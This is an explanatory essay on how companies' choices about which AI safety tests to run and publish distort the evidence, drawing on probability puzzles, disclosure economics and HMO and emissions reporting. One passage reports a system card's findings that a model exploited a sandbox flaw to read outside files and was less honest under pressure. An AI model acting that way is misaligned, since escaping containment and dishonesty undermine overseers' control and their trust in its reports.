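# Selection effects in voluntary AI safety disclosures and published case studies

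## What does it mean for published safety evidence to be selected?

Voluntary AI safety disclosures contain safety information that companies building or using artificial intelligence publish without being legally required to. They supply most of what outsiders know about how AI systems behave in tests. The companies decide whether to run the tests and which results to release, so the published record is a sample chosen by the organisations it describes. This distorts the record through a selection effect, because which evidence becomes public is related to how safe the systems are.

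Most of these disclosures are system cards, safety frameworks or case studies. A system card, also called a model card, is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests, usually published when the model is released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, the misuse of AI agents and the model's own welfare. These cards now appear in quick succession. Anthropic issued one for the preceding models in June, and by 11 November Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing the card for the next models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

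A safety framework is a developer's standing document on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, commits it to evaluate its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish the findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model GPT-6 Astra gives an example of how OpenAI uses its own, the Preparedness Framework. Astra was the company's first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to attack them, even in many well-defended systems and without a human directing each step. OpenAI therefore strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model.

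A case study is narrower. It is a published account of how one organisation tested or managed one AI application. For example, a hospital (the deployer) that uses a language model to summarise patients' records might describe, together with an outside testing firm (the tester), how often the summaries left out something important. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation gathered such accounts in a 2025 pilot that paired deployers with testers.

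Anthropic lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the regimes its compliance framework serves, so part of what it publishes may now be legally required rather than voluntary. But a company that must publish a report can still have considerable freedom over what it includes.

### The choices between a test and its reader

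Selection starts before any result exists, when a company decides whether to test at all. A company that never tests for a dangerous capability has no unfavourable result to withhold. A company may also decide whether to join a programme whose members agree to publish something, such as a government pilot, and it has a reason not to join if it expects to do badly.

A developer then has to decide what to test, and Anthropic's September card shows how much discretion even a developer that publishes a great deal has. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic chose which to evaluate according to context. Unless it notes otherwise, it tested the final versions, although training also produces earlier snapshots and a "helpful-only" variant with no safeguards. It ran most of the evaluations in-house. Anthropic labels the configuration it chose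 throughout, so readers can tell which one was tested, but not how the other would have scored.

After the tests have run, somebody decides which runs to keep. A team may have good grounds for discarding a run (a crashed server, a faulty prompt), but the same discretion would also allow it to discard a bad score. If outsiders cannot observe that a test took place, the company can drop unfavourable results undetected. This practice, called hidden testing, matters more than almost any other choice in the chain.

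The company also decides whether to publish, and how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an August document on catastrophic risks, has a section on the scope of its redactions and another on its coverage of models that the company has not released. The company also chooses how to describe its results. The September card describes a test of whether the model could carry out an influence campaign. The helpful-only variant scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (so easy that strong models score alike) and used simulated people as its targets. Those reasons are sensible, but a reader who saw only the word "inconclusive" would not know that the score fell within the Tier 2 range.

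Companies can revise safety documents after publishing them. Two days after issuing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected its description of one set of results and changed the model's name on figures in three sections. OpenAI (2026) noted in a 22 September entry in the GPT-6 Astra system card's change log that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added results on the new versions to an appendix. Both companies dated these changes and made them public. If a company revised a document without a log, readers would have to compare it with old copies to find the changes.

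None of these choices requires bad faith, and developers sometimes choose a less flattering option. In the September card, Anthropic discloses that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a vulnerability in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. The card also reports that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. But readers cannot tell from the published results alone how much bad news goes unpublished, or what kind.

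### Why the rule matters as well as the result

The Monty Hall problem shows why the way evidence was selected is part of the evidence. A game show contestant faces three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers a switch to door 2. Most people first think that the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car, so switching makes no difference.

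*Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (Rosenthal, 2008) solves the Monty Hall problem with a rule called the Proportionality Principle. If several possibilities start out equally likely, then after an observation their probabilities are proportional to how likely each made that observation. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. The host always opens an unchosen door with a goat behind it, and picks at random when there are two. If the car is behind door 1, the host opens door 3 half the time. If it is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3. If it is behind door 3, the host never does. The proportions are 1/2 to 1 to 0, so door 1 has a probability of 1/3, door 2 has 2/3, and the contestant should switch.

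Changing only the host's rule changes the odds. In one of Rosenthal's variants, the host slips and opens door 3 by accident, revealing a goat. This is equally likely whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so the chances are even. In another variant, the host always opens the lowest-numbered door available. He opens door 3 only when the car is behind door 2, so switching is certain to win. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) adds a host who opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, so switching is certain to lose. In every game the contestant sees the same open door and the same goat but can't see the host's rule, and the probability that the first pick was right is 1/3 in the original game and 1/2, 0 and 1 in the three variants.

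Yudkowsky's other example is closer to a safety report. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips, the probability that the coin favours heads rises to 89%. If the speaker is listing every head, the other seven flips were tails and the probability drops to about 6%.

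Philosophers discuss the underlying mistake under the heading of total evidence. Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, argue that the intuitive answer to the Monty Hall problem risks violating Rudolf Carnap's 1947 principle that a judgement of probability must rest on all the available evidence. The contestant has learned that door 3 hides a goat and that the host opened door 3, but the intuitive answer rests only on the first fact. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, gives a plainer example. One statistic gives the chance that Jones, who is between fifty and sixty, will live another fifteen years. Another gives a lower chance for people between fifty-five and sixty-five, a group that also includes Jones. Neither figure is right for Jones, because the two facts together put Jones between fifty-five and sixty.

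Suppes was suspicious of Carnap's requirement of total evidence, pointing out that people forecast the weather and catch balls without listing everything they know. This is a fair objection to demanding a complete inventory, but a reader of safety reports only needs to treat the company's choice to publish a result as part of the evidence.

Interpreting selected evidence requires knowing the rule that selected it. The statistician Glenn Shafer argued in 1985 that one may update a probability on a new fact only if a protocol had identified that fact beforehand as something one might learn. Shafer (2021), in *On the History and Limitations of Probability Updating*, explains the idea with a branching tree in which each fork is one observation and the learner is always at some point on the tree. Three yes-or-no observations in a fixed order generate 256 possible events, but only a handful correspond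 to a point the learner could reach. Shafer concludes that people often cannot supply a probability model for their whole process of learning, and that updating rules are therefore one limited set of tools among several. Readers of system cards are often in this position because they see the results but are not told the rule that selected them.

One can sometimes safely ignore the protocol. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern point out that being told something may carry more information than the fact that it is true. Being told adds nothing further if the message is equally likely to be received in every situation where it would be true. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random", and Grünwald and Halpern show that it does not hold often. A small calculation shows that it holds for one common way of filtering test results and fails for another.

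### An example with 100 firms

Suppose 100 firms each have one AI system. Fifty systems are sound and fifty are unsound, and outsiders cannot tell which. A sound system passes a certain safety test with probability 0.9, and an unsound one with probability 0.3. If every firm runs the test once, on average 45 sound and 15 unsound systems pass, while 5 sound and 35 unsound ones fail. Since 45 of the 60 passing systems are sound, a pass raises the probability that a system is sound from 50% to 75%.

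If firms instead publish passes and withhold failures, a firm that publishes a pass still has a 75% chance of having a sound system, because 45 of the 60 firms that publish have one. The condition that Grünwald and Halpern describe holds here, because any firm with a pass is certain to publish it, whether or not its system is sound. But the reader now sees 60 reports with a pass rate of 100%, when the true rate was 60%. Only 5 of the 40 silent firms have sound systems, so a silent firm has a 12.5% chance of having one.

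In the next case, each firm can run three independent tests and publish one pass without mentioning the others. A sound system fails all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, so its firm almost always has a pass to publish. An unsound system fails all three with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343, so its firm has a pass to publish 65.7% of the time. About 83 firms now publish, 50 with sound systems and 33 with unsound ones, so only about 60% of published passes come from sound systems. The reports could be identical to those from firms that ran a single test.

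| What the firm does | Sound firms | Unsound firms | Probability that such a firm is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs one test, publishes a pass | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| Runs one test, stays silent | 5 | 35 | 12.5% |
| Runs three tests, publishes one pass | 49.95 | 32.85 | 60% |
| Runs three tests, stays silent | 0.05 | 17.15 | 0.3% |

A published pass is weaker evidence when the firm ran more hidden tests. It raises the probability of soundness from 50% to 66% if the firm ran two tests, but only to 51% if it ran ten. If a firm ran three tests and published every result, three passes would put the probability at 96%, and one pass with two failures would put it at 6%. When the firm publishes only one pass and hides the other results, the reader can't tell these two records apart. Hidden testing also breaks the condition for ignoring the protocol, because a firm that passed only the second test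 is certain to publish that test, whereas a firm that passed all three might publish a different one.

Selection among firms, where each firm has one result and decides whether to publish it, gives readers a false picture of the industry, though they can still take each published pass at face value. Selection among tests, where each firm picks from several results, makes the published pass itself weaker evidence than it seems.

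### Three inferences from the same report

A reader may use a published result to judge the company that disclosed it, the companies that stayed silent, or all companies and systems. These inferences go wrong for different reasons, and evidence that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

To draw an inference about the discloser, a reader needs to know how many tests lie behind the published one and which firms chose to be tested. The 75% in the example assumed that every firm took the test. If 30 of the 50 unsound firms suspected their systems were unsound and stayed away, 45 sound and 6 unsound systems would pass, and a system with a published pass would have an 88% chance of being sound. If the unsound firms all took the test because they wanted a badge, and half of the sound ones did not bother, the chance would be 60%. Selection among firms can therefore make a pass stronger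 or weaker evidence when firms act on private knowledge of their own systems. It seldom makes a pass uninformative, and Yudkowsky warns against treating "that argument was filtered" as a licence to ignore whatever one dislikes. A pass that implies a 60% chance is weak evidence, but it should still raise the estimate of a reader who began at 50%.

What a reader can infer about a silent company, one that could have published a given kind of evidence but didn't, depends on why it is silent. The 12.5% figure holds only if every silent firm ran the test and failed. If half of the sound firms and half of the unsound ones had instead never tested because of the cost, 70 firms would be silent. On average, 27.5 of them would be sound, so the probability that a silent firm is sound would be 39%. Silence would still count against a firm, but far less. Economists' "unravelling" argument is that readers'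 suspicion of silence should push every company except the worst to disclose. How much a reader can conclude from silence depends largely on how far this happens in practice.

To draw conclusions about the population, a reader needs the denominator, which is the total number of companies, systems or tests from which the published ones came. Statistical corrections can sometimes substitute for a missing denominator, but they require assumptions about how the published cases were selected. Without either, a reader who sees the 60 passes in the example cannot tell whether they came from an industry of 100 firms in which 40 failed, or from one of 1,000 in which 940 failed or never ran a test.

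## Why does competition not force every company to disclose?

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the unravelling argument in 1981. It starts with the company that has the best results. That company has a reason to publish them, and doing so makes its silent competitors look worse. If this held for AI, readers could find out which systems were unsafe without a law, but the argument often fails.

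### How silence becomes bad news

Jiang's lecture slides on corporate disclosure, *Module 4*, give a simple version. A manager wants to sell a firm for as much as possible. The firm's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The manager knows the value and can prove it, but buyers know only the range.

Suppose buyers start by offering the average, 1/2, for any firm whose manager stays silent. A manager whose firm is worth 0.8 would lose 0.3 by accepting and therefore discloses, as does every other manager whose firm is worth more than 1/2. Buyers conclude that silent firms are worth between 0 and 1/2 and cut their offer to 1/4. Now the managers of firms worth between 1/4 and 1/2 do better by disclosing. The offer falls to 1/8, then to 1/16, and keeps falling until every manager has a reason to disclose except one whose firm is worth nothing.

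Suppose there were a stable cutoff, with every firm above it disclosing and every firm below it staying silent. A firm exactly at the cutoff would have to do equally well either way. It would be valued at the cutoff if it disclosed and at the average of all firms at or below the cutoff if it stayed silent. That average is lower than the cutoff unless the cutoff is zero, so no cutoff above zero is stable.

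Dranove and Jin (2010) point out in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* that the pressure to disclose comes from sceptical buyers and would apply to a monopolist as well as to competing sellers. They list eight assumptions behind the result that every seller discloses. Disclosure must be free, and sellers must have complete information about their own quality. Quality must vary along one well-defined dimension, and buyers must have the same tastes and be willing to pay for higher quality. Buyers must also know the range of quality on offer and draw the right conclusion from silence. Finally, competing sellers must not act strategically towards one another.

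Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos (*Learning to Disclose*, 2020) add that disclosures must be credible and that the audience must know the company has the information. If nobody can check a disclosure, a bad company can make the same claims as a good one. Readers may still learn something, but they learn less as their interests diverge from the company's. In the extreme case they learn nothing, which economists call a "babbling" equilibrium.

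### When disclosure costs something

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 studied what happens when disclosure is costly. If disclosure costs c for the same range of firms, a firm of quality v ends up with v − c after disclosing. Firms with quality below a cutoff t stay silent, and buyers value each of them at their average quality, t/2. A firm at the cutoff does equally well either way, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

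Suppose the best firm is worth 1 and disclosure costs c. Only firms worth more than 2c disclose. If the cost is 0.1, every firm worth less than 0.2 stays silent. At a cost of 0.25, half of all firms are silent, and at 0.5 nobody discloses. Buyers still treat silence as bad news, but they value a silent firm at c rather than zero. Some silent firms are only slightly worse than firms that disclose.

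The cost of disclosure can include much more than the expense of preparing a report, because a disclosure may also reveal something useful to competitors or draw politicians' attention. According to Dranove and Jin, Jovanovic showed that when cost is the only reason for silence, mandatory disclosure leads to more disclosure than is worth the cost.

### When readers cannot tell who has evidence

Unravelling also requires readers to be sure that a silent company has something to reveal. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in 1985. In his model, each company has evidence of its quality with probability p, regardless of what that quality is, and a company without evidence cannot prove that it has none.

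Buyers now face a mixture of silent firms. A share 1 − p of all firms has no evidence, and the average quality of these firms is 1/2. A further share, pt, has evidence of a quality below the cutoff t and hides it. The average quality of these firms is t/2. Buyers offer the weighted average of the two groups, and the firm at the cutoff does equally well either way when that offer equals t:

t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

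Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p))/p. The cutoff is 0.41 if half the firms have evidence and 0.24 if 90% do.

| Firms that have evidence | Quality below which they hide it | Share of all firms that are silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
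| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When a few firms have no evidence to disclose, many more can therefore hide bad results, because outsiders can't tell the two groups apart. In the last row, only one firm in a hundred lacks evidence, but one in ten stays silent, and nine out of ten of those silent firms are hiding a bad result.

The 100 firms in the earlier example were in the same position. A silent firm had a 12.5% chance of being sound if every firm had tested, and a 39% chance if only half had. A firm that failed its test therefore benefits from staying silent, because outsiders can't distinguish it from firms that never tested. If it published the failure, they would put its chance of being sound at 12.5%. If it stayed silent, they would put it at 21% even if 90% of the firms had tested.

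How suspicious a reader should be of silence also depends on the law. If investors can sue a company for hiding bad news, the company has more reason to reveal it, so silence is more reassuring. Companies with good news then have less need to announce it. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds that the risk of litigation over undisclosed bad news crowds out positive disclosures.

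### Audiences that disagree and competitors that react

In *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), Philip Bond and Yao Zeng explain why a company might stay silent if it doesn't know what its audience wants. Suppose a company can disclose a number x between 0 and 1. Half of its possible buyers would pay x and the other half 1 − x, and the company cannot tell in advance which kind it will meet. If it discloses, it receives 1/2 on average whatever x is, but a company at 0.9 will receive either 0.9 or 0.1. If silent companies come equally from both ends of the range, both kinds of buyer will pay about 0.5 for a silent one, so a company at 0.9 that dislikes risk will prefer silence.

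Bond and Zeng's explanation requires a company to be uncertain about readers' tastes and to dislike risk. A company that cared only about its average payoff could still compare disclosure with silence in the usual way, and unravelling would still occur. When companies dislike risk, those with extreme information stay silent and those in the middle disclose, so a silent company could be very good or very bad by any one reader's standard.

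Bond and Zeng cite a 2015 study by Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith, who found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. This fits the theory, although a famous school may also withhold its ranking because applicants already know how good it is.

Competition can discourage disclosure. In a model by Hotz and Xiao, firms differ in more than one respect and customers have different preferences. Under some patterns of preference, information about quality makes customers more willing to switch, which forces competing firms to cut their prices. Even a high-quality firm may then prefer not to disclose, although disclosure has no direct cost. Dranove and Jin describe a related result by Oliver Board, in which two competitors keep quiet because disclosure would intensify price competition.

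Dranove and Jin also discuss disclosures that damage a whole industry. Cigarette makers were reluctant to reveal the long-term harm of smoking, even if their own brand was less harmful, because the news would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. A company may also fear setting a precedent, because if it publishes a good result this year, it may feel obliged to publish next year's, which could be worse.

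### Deciding whether to test

A company with no evidence may have chosen not to look for any. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found what they call a paradox, in which a seller will test and disclose unless disclosure is mandatory.

The explanation is what buyers infer from silence. When disclosure is voluntary, a seller that has not tested cannot easily prove it, so buyers suspect that it tested and disliked the result. If testing is free, the seller might as well test and publish. When sellers must publish any results they have, buyers conclude that a silent seller has not tested, and they treat it as average.

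In the uniform example, a firm that tests under compulsory disclosure sells for its true quality, which is 1/2 on average. A firm that doesn't test also sells for 1/2, so a firm gains nothing on average by testing. Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and half of the firms have evidence. A silent firm sells for 0.41. A firm that tests sells for its true quality if that is above 0.41 and for 0.41 otherwise, which averages 0.59. Because it can hide a bad result, a firm would pay up to 0.17 for the test.

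More testing isn't always better for society. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that can raise the value of a thing from foreknowledge, which cannot. The firms in the uniform example are acquiring foreknowledge, because a test changes a firm's price without making the firm better. Shavell concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. Letting buyers stay silent may be necessary to encourage useful investigation.

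That conclusion leaves open whether firms should have to disclose the results of safety tests, which can help people avoid harm. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to find out how harmful their products are. Consumers benefit if firms have to disclose whatever they know, but firms find out more if they can withhold bad results. Either rule can be better for society, depending on which effect is larger.

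Liability changes the comparison between mandatory and voluntary disclosure. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Consumers in Polinsky and Shavell's model then don't need to know the risk, and both disclosure rules lead to the same outcome. Under a negligence standard, a firm that took proper care owes nothing, so the trade-off between the two rules remains.

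A government could avoid the trade-off by requiring firms to test as well as disclose. Polinsky and Shavell accept that this would be best if regulators knew exactly which tests to require, but in practice regulators don't. American rules required bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, so a firm could comply without learning how the brakes performed in other conditions.

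Companies also often know something about a model before they formally test it. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* extends the analysis to owners who start out better informed than buyers and finds that compulsory disclosure no longer produces the ideal outcome. A developer that has used its own model for months probably starts out better informed in this way.

### Testing in private

Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, asks whether a regulator should want to watch a company's tests as they happen. The answer depends on how much their safety standards differ. For example, a regulator might leave a product on the market only if it is at least 70% likely to be safe, while the company would continue to sell it at 20%. Both initially put the likelihood at 75%. More testing may settle whether the product is safe, but if it remains inconclusive, the lack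 of a clear result gradually lowers their estimate, eventually to 50%.

If the regulator can see the tests, the company stops when the figure reaches 70%, because it might lose a product it still wants to sell if it went further. By stopping, it gives up the chance of finding conclusive proof of danger, which would have persuaded both the company and the regulator to withdraw the product. If it could test in private, it would continue and report any such proof it found, so in this case hidden testing leaves both sides better off.

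If the company's standard is closer to the regulator's, say 45%, the company may care enough about finding a serious danger to finish testing even while the regulator watches. In that case, letting it test in private does not lead to more testing and only allows it to hide an inconclusive result that would have led the regulator to withdraw the product.

Herresthal applies this to registries of medical trials, which could discourage companies from looking for problems after a drug goes on sale. The argument is a limited defence of secrecy in AI because it assumes that a company will report a danger serious enough to alarm it, and that the company discloses either all of its findings or none. An AI developer may be able to run three tests and publish only the one it passed.

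Companies may also choose the form of a test with disclosure in mind. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023) models a company whose test sometimes produces no evidence, so the company can hide a result by claiming the test produced none. If the test is likely enough to produce no evidence, the company chooses one that reveals only whether quality is above or below a threshold. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) likewise finds that pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. A seller that intends to hide any failure gains little from learning how badly it failed. A report that a model stayed below a danger threshold, without the score, gives readers the same limited information as a pass/fail test.

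### How people read silence in experiments

Laboratory experiments can remove most of the complications above. In these experiments, disclosure is free, the person deciding whether to disclose always has the information, and everyone knows what everyone else wants. If unravelling still fails, the likely cause is how people reason about silence.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment with a simple game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information and a receiver then had to act. They also asked both sides what they believed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information.

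Senders therefore had good reason to withhold. In a version of the uniform example, suppose firms with quality below t stay silent. A share n of buyers is naive and values any silent firm at 1/2, while the others reason correctly and value it at t/2. If the price of a silent firm is the average of these valuations, then t = n/(1 + n). With half of the buyers naive, the bottom third of firms stay silent. With a fifth naive, the bottom sixth still do, so the careful buyers only partly protect the naive ones.

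Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when people did not get repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to distrust silence if they regularly find out what it concealed. Bourveau and colleagues likewise note that, in other experiments, players in repeated disclosure games appear to revise their beliefs and move closer to full disclosure. This learning seems to depend on finding out the truth soon after each guess.

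A newer experiment more closely resembles the choice of which AI tests to report. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), a sender sees the true state of the world and a set of noisy but verifiable signals about it. The sender can show a limited number of signals and wants the receiver to guess high, while the receiver wants to guess correctly. The experiment varied how many signals senders could show (up to one or up to three) and how many they had to choose from (no more than they could show, ten, or fifty). Receivers knew both numbers.

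Senders often concealed unfavourable signals when they could show everything. When they had many signals to choose from, concealment almost disappeared and they showed their best ones instead. Receivers became more sceptical as the number of available signals grew, but not sceptical enough. They misjudged concealed and selected evidence by similar amounts, but selection distorted their guesses more overall because it was far more common.

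A rule that obliged senders to show a fixed number of signals would have little effect when they had many to choose from, because they were already showing the required number. Farina and colleagues also warn that such a rule can have mixed effects even when senders cannot choose which signals to show. A minority of senders avoided showing favourable signals when the true state was bad, apparently because they disliked deceiving people. Their silence was informative, and compulsory disclosure would have removed that information.

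### Health plans, salad dressing and streetcars

American health plans offer a test of unravelling outside the laboratory. Health maintenance organisations (HMOs) could choose whether to make their quality scores public. Jin found in *Competition and disclosure incentives* that disclosure was less complete than the theory predicts. Plans used disclosure to set themselves apart from competitors, but disclosure rates were lower in highly competitive markets, which is evidence against the view that competition leads companies to disclose.

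*Study questions whether competition among HMOs will inherently improve care quality* summarizes 2005 research by Dennis Scanlon, Shailender Swaminathan, Michael Chernew and others, who had quality results for health plans that published them and plans that did not. The plans that published scored significantly better on average on both of the standard sets of quality measures. Readers could reasonably have treated silence as bad news, yet some plans still chose not to publish.

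Some health plans published their quality scores and later stopped. Danny McCormick and other researchers examined whether plans' scores in 1997 and 1998 predicted which plans would stop disclosing them publicly the following year. In an account carried by PNHP, an American doctors' advocacy group, McCormick accused many plans of "manipulating the system" and making the public believe that quality was better than it was. Several vendors of legal AI tools have also withdrawn from a benchmark.

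*Incentives for voluntary disclosure of quality information in HMO markets* (Jung) found that unravelling was an important force in bringing about disclosure but did not run to completion. Jung suggests that good scores can attract members with high medical costs, whom health plans would prefer to avoid. A plan may therefore have a reason to withhold its scores even if its care is good.

Food labels gave a similar result. In a 2000 study, Alan Mathios compared salad dressing labels before and after disclosure of nutritional content became compulsory. Farina and colleagues count this study among the field evidence that companies conceal more than the theory predicts. Makers could easily measure fat content and shoppers could easily understand the figure, so neither cost nor doubt about whether the maker had the information seems a good explanation for a missing label. It is more plausible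 that customers were not suspicious when a label was missing.

American streetcar companies in the 1890s came much closer to full disclosure. They were raising large sums from distant investors to pay for electrification, and no general law required them to publish their earnings. In March 1895 the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle*, a leading financial newspaper, began a quarterly supplement with information on almost all of them. Bourveau and colleagues collected its first eight issues and a trade journal's 1894 supplement, and followed companies in the north-east of the country.

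The setting suited the theory unusually well. Investors knew that the companies had earnings figures, the newspaper paid the direct cost of publishing them, and local people could check a company's business by watching its cars. There was also an accepted measure of quality, earnings relative to invested capital, which accounted for 58% of the variation in share prices between companies.

About 75% of the companies disclosed in the first supplement, and 95% had done so by the seventh. The average quality of the companies that had not disclosed fell over time, because the better ones disclosed first. Unravelling predicts this pattern, but it took about two years instead of happening at once.

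Bourveau and colleagues attribute the delay to companies that had not thought far enough ahead. In their model, some companies disclose at random. Others reason one step and disclose only if they are above average. Companies that reason a second step realise that investors will now mark down silent companies, so they disclose at a lower cutoff. In the uniform example these cutoffs would be 1/2 and 1/4, the first two stages of the unravelling argument. They estimate that many companies began with few steps of reasoning and used more in later issues.

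There are two reasons to be cautious about the 95%. Bourveau and colleagues counted a company as disclosing from its first publication onwards, even if it later stopped, so the share could not fall, although they found that companies usually continued to disclose. Their figures for the declining quality of silent companies cover only those that eventually published, because nobody can calculate the earnings ratio of a company that never did.

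### Which failures plausibly affect AI safety tests?

The streetcar companies shared a measure of quality that investors understood, but AI safety has no comparable measure. A model can be good at refusing dangerous requests but poor at resisting manipulation, and each developer can choose different tests and configurations. Selection from a large pool is therefore the most serious problem. Anthropic's September card showed how many versions of a single model a developer could test, and adding more tests is easy. Receivers in the experiment by Farina and colleagues were too trusting even though they knew how many signals the sender had. Readers of a system card do not know that number, so they are less likely to adjust correctly.

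How much readers can infer from a developer's silence depends on how likely they think it is that the developer has a result to report. Frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, often have safety frameworks that commit them to particular tests. If a developer has promised to test for a dangerous capability and then reports nothing about it, few readers will believe that it has no result, so its silence should count heavily against it. The same developer may also have run informal experiments on unfinished models that nobody outside the company knows about, and readers can infer very little from its silence about those.

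A hospital or bank that uses somebody else's model may never have tested it because it lacks the money or expertise. Its silence is closer to the 39% case than to the 12.5% case, and readers should not assume that it is hiding a failure.

Companies may also withhold results because disclosure could harm them or the public, particularly when the tests concern dangerous capabilities. Full results on how a model finds security holes might help attackers or show competitors how the developer works. These are legitimate reasons for secrecy, but a developer with an embarrassing result can give the same ones, and a reader who sees only a redaction cannot tell the difference. In Dye's model, companies with bad news are similarly hard to distinguish from companies that have no evidence to disclose.

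Audiences for AI disclosures also want different things. A high score for autonomous cyberattacks may impress a customer who wants a capable security tool but alarm a regulator. A developer unsure who will react more strongly might prefer to withhold both very high and very low scores. This explanation is less convincing for results that everyone would dislike, such as evidence that a model lies to its users.

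Readers of AI disclosures may stay inexperienced for longer than streetcar investors did in the 1890s. Those investors could compare new earnings figures with share prices every quarter. Someone who trusts an AI company that doesn't disclose may never learn that its system was unsafe, or may learn it only after a rare accident. New system cards every few months give readers plenty of practice at reading disclosures, but little feedback on what the missing ones would have contained.

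Compulsory disclosure is probably less likely to discourage tests that developers need anyway. Developers have to measure whether their safeguards work in order to improve them, and some have publicly promised to test for catastrophic risks. Disclosure rules are more likely to discourage optional searches for rare or embarrassing behaviour, which a developer can stop without damaging its product. They are most likely to discourage testing by companies that only use AI, since these companies can often run a system without testing it at all.

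## What did voluntary environmental reporting reveal about the companies that joined?

Researchers who study pollution can sometimes learn what companies did not volunteer, which readers of AI safety disclosures seldom can. American law requires power companies to report the fuel they burn and factories to report the toxic chemicals they release, whether or not they have joined a voluntary scheme. Researchers could therefore check companies' voluntary reports against their actual emissions, and compare the joiners with companies that stayed out. In two well-studied schemes, contrary to what the unravelling argument would suggest, the joiners either polluted more than comparable companies or had rising emissions while other companies' emissions fell.

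### The greenhouse gas registry

The Energy Policy Act of 1992 set up a public database, run by the US Department of Energy, in which companies could record their greenhouse gas emissions and any reductions. According to the Federal Register's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006), 417 organisations, including utilities, manufacturers and coal mines, reported between 1995 and the 2004 reporting year. Participants could expect good publicity and better relations with regulators. Some also hoped their recorded cuts would earn them credits if the government later limited emissions. Lewis (2025), writing for a free-market think tank in *Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*, says the department decided in 2005 that it had no authority to award such credits.

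The department kept the rules loose to attract as many members as possible. A company could choose which gases to include, whether to report on the whole business or on single projects, and whether to claim a cut in total emissions or in emissions per unit of output. It could count savings at its own power stations, savings by its customers, or carbon absorbed by trees. The baseline could be a year between 1987 and 1990, an average of those years, or an estimate of what emissions would otherwise have been. According to GAO's *Department of Energy*, a 1998 summary by Congress's audit office, officials checked for arithmetic errors and inconsistencies, and each company certified the accuracy of its own report.

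Suppose a utility saves 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by making one power station more efficient, while rising demand adds 500,000 tonnes at its other stations. It could truthfully report a reduction of 100,000 tonnes even though its total emissions rose by 400,000. An AI firm that runs three safety tests and publishes only the one it passed selects its evidence in the same way.

Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared what electric utilities reported to the registry with their actual emissions. They could do this because utilities must report their fuel use to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. A company officer signs that report, an accountant certifies it, and a false one can bring significant penalties.

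Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, calculate a utility's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burned. Coal contains 25.97 million tonnes of carbon per quadrillion British thermal units, and natural gas contains 14.47 million. Burning the fuel turns the carbon into carbon dioxide, which weighs about 3.7 times as much. Capturing carbon at power stations was not practical at the time, so all the carbon in the fuel was emitted. A utility that burned a hundredth of a quadrillion units of coal therefore emitted about 960,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

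As a group, the utilities in the registry reported reductions while their emissions increased over time, whereas those outside it reduced their emissions. According to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), which describes an earlier draft of the study, 323 of 550 reports came from utilities whose emissions were rising. Lyon said at the time that the companies were not lying but "taking advantage of lax and inconsistent reporting rules".

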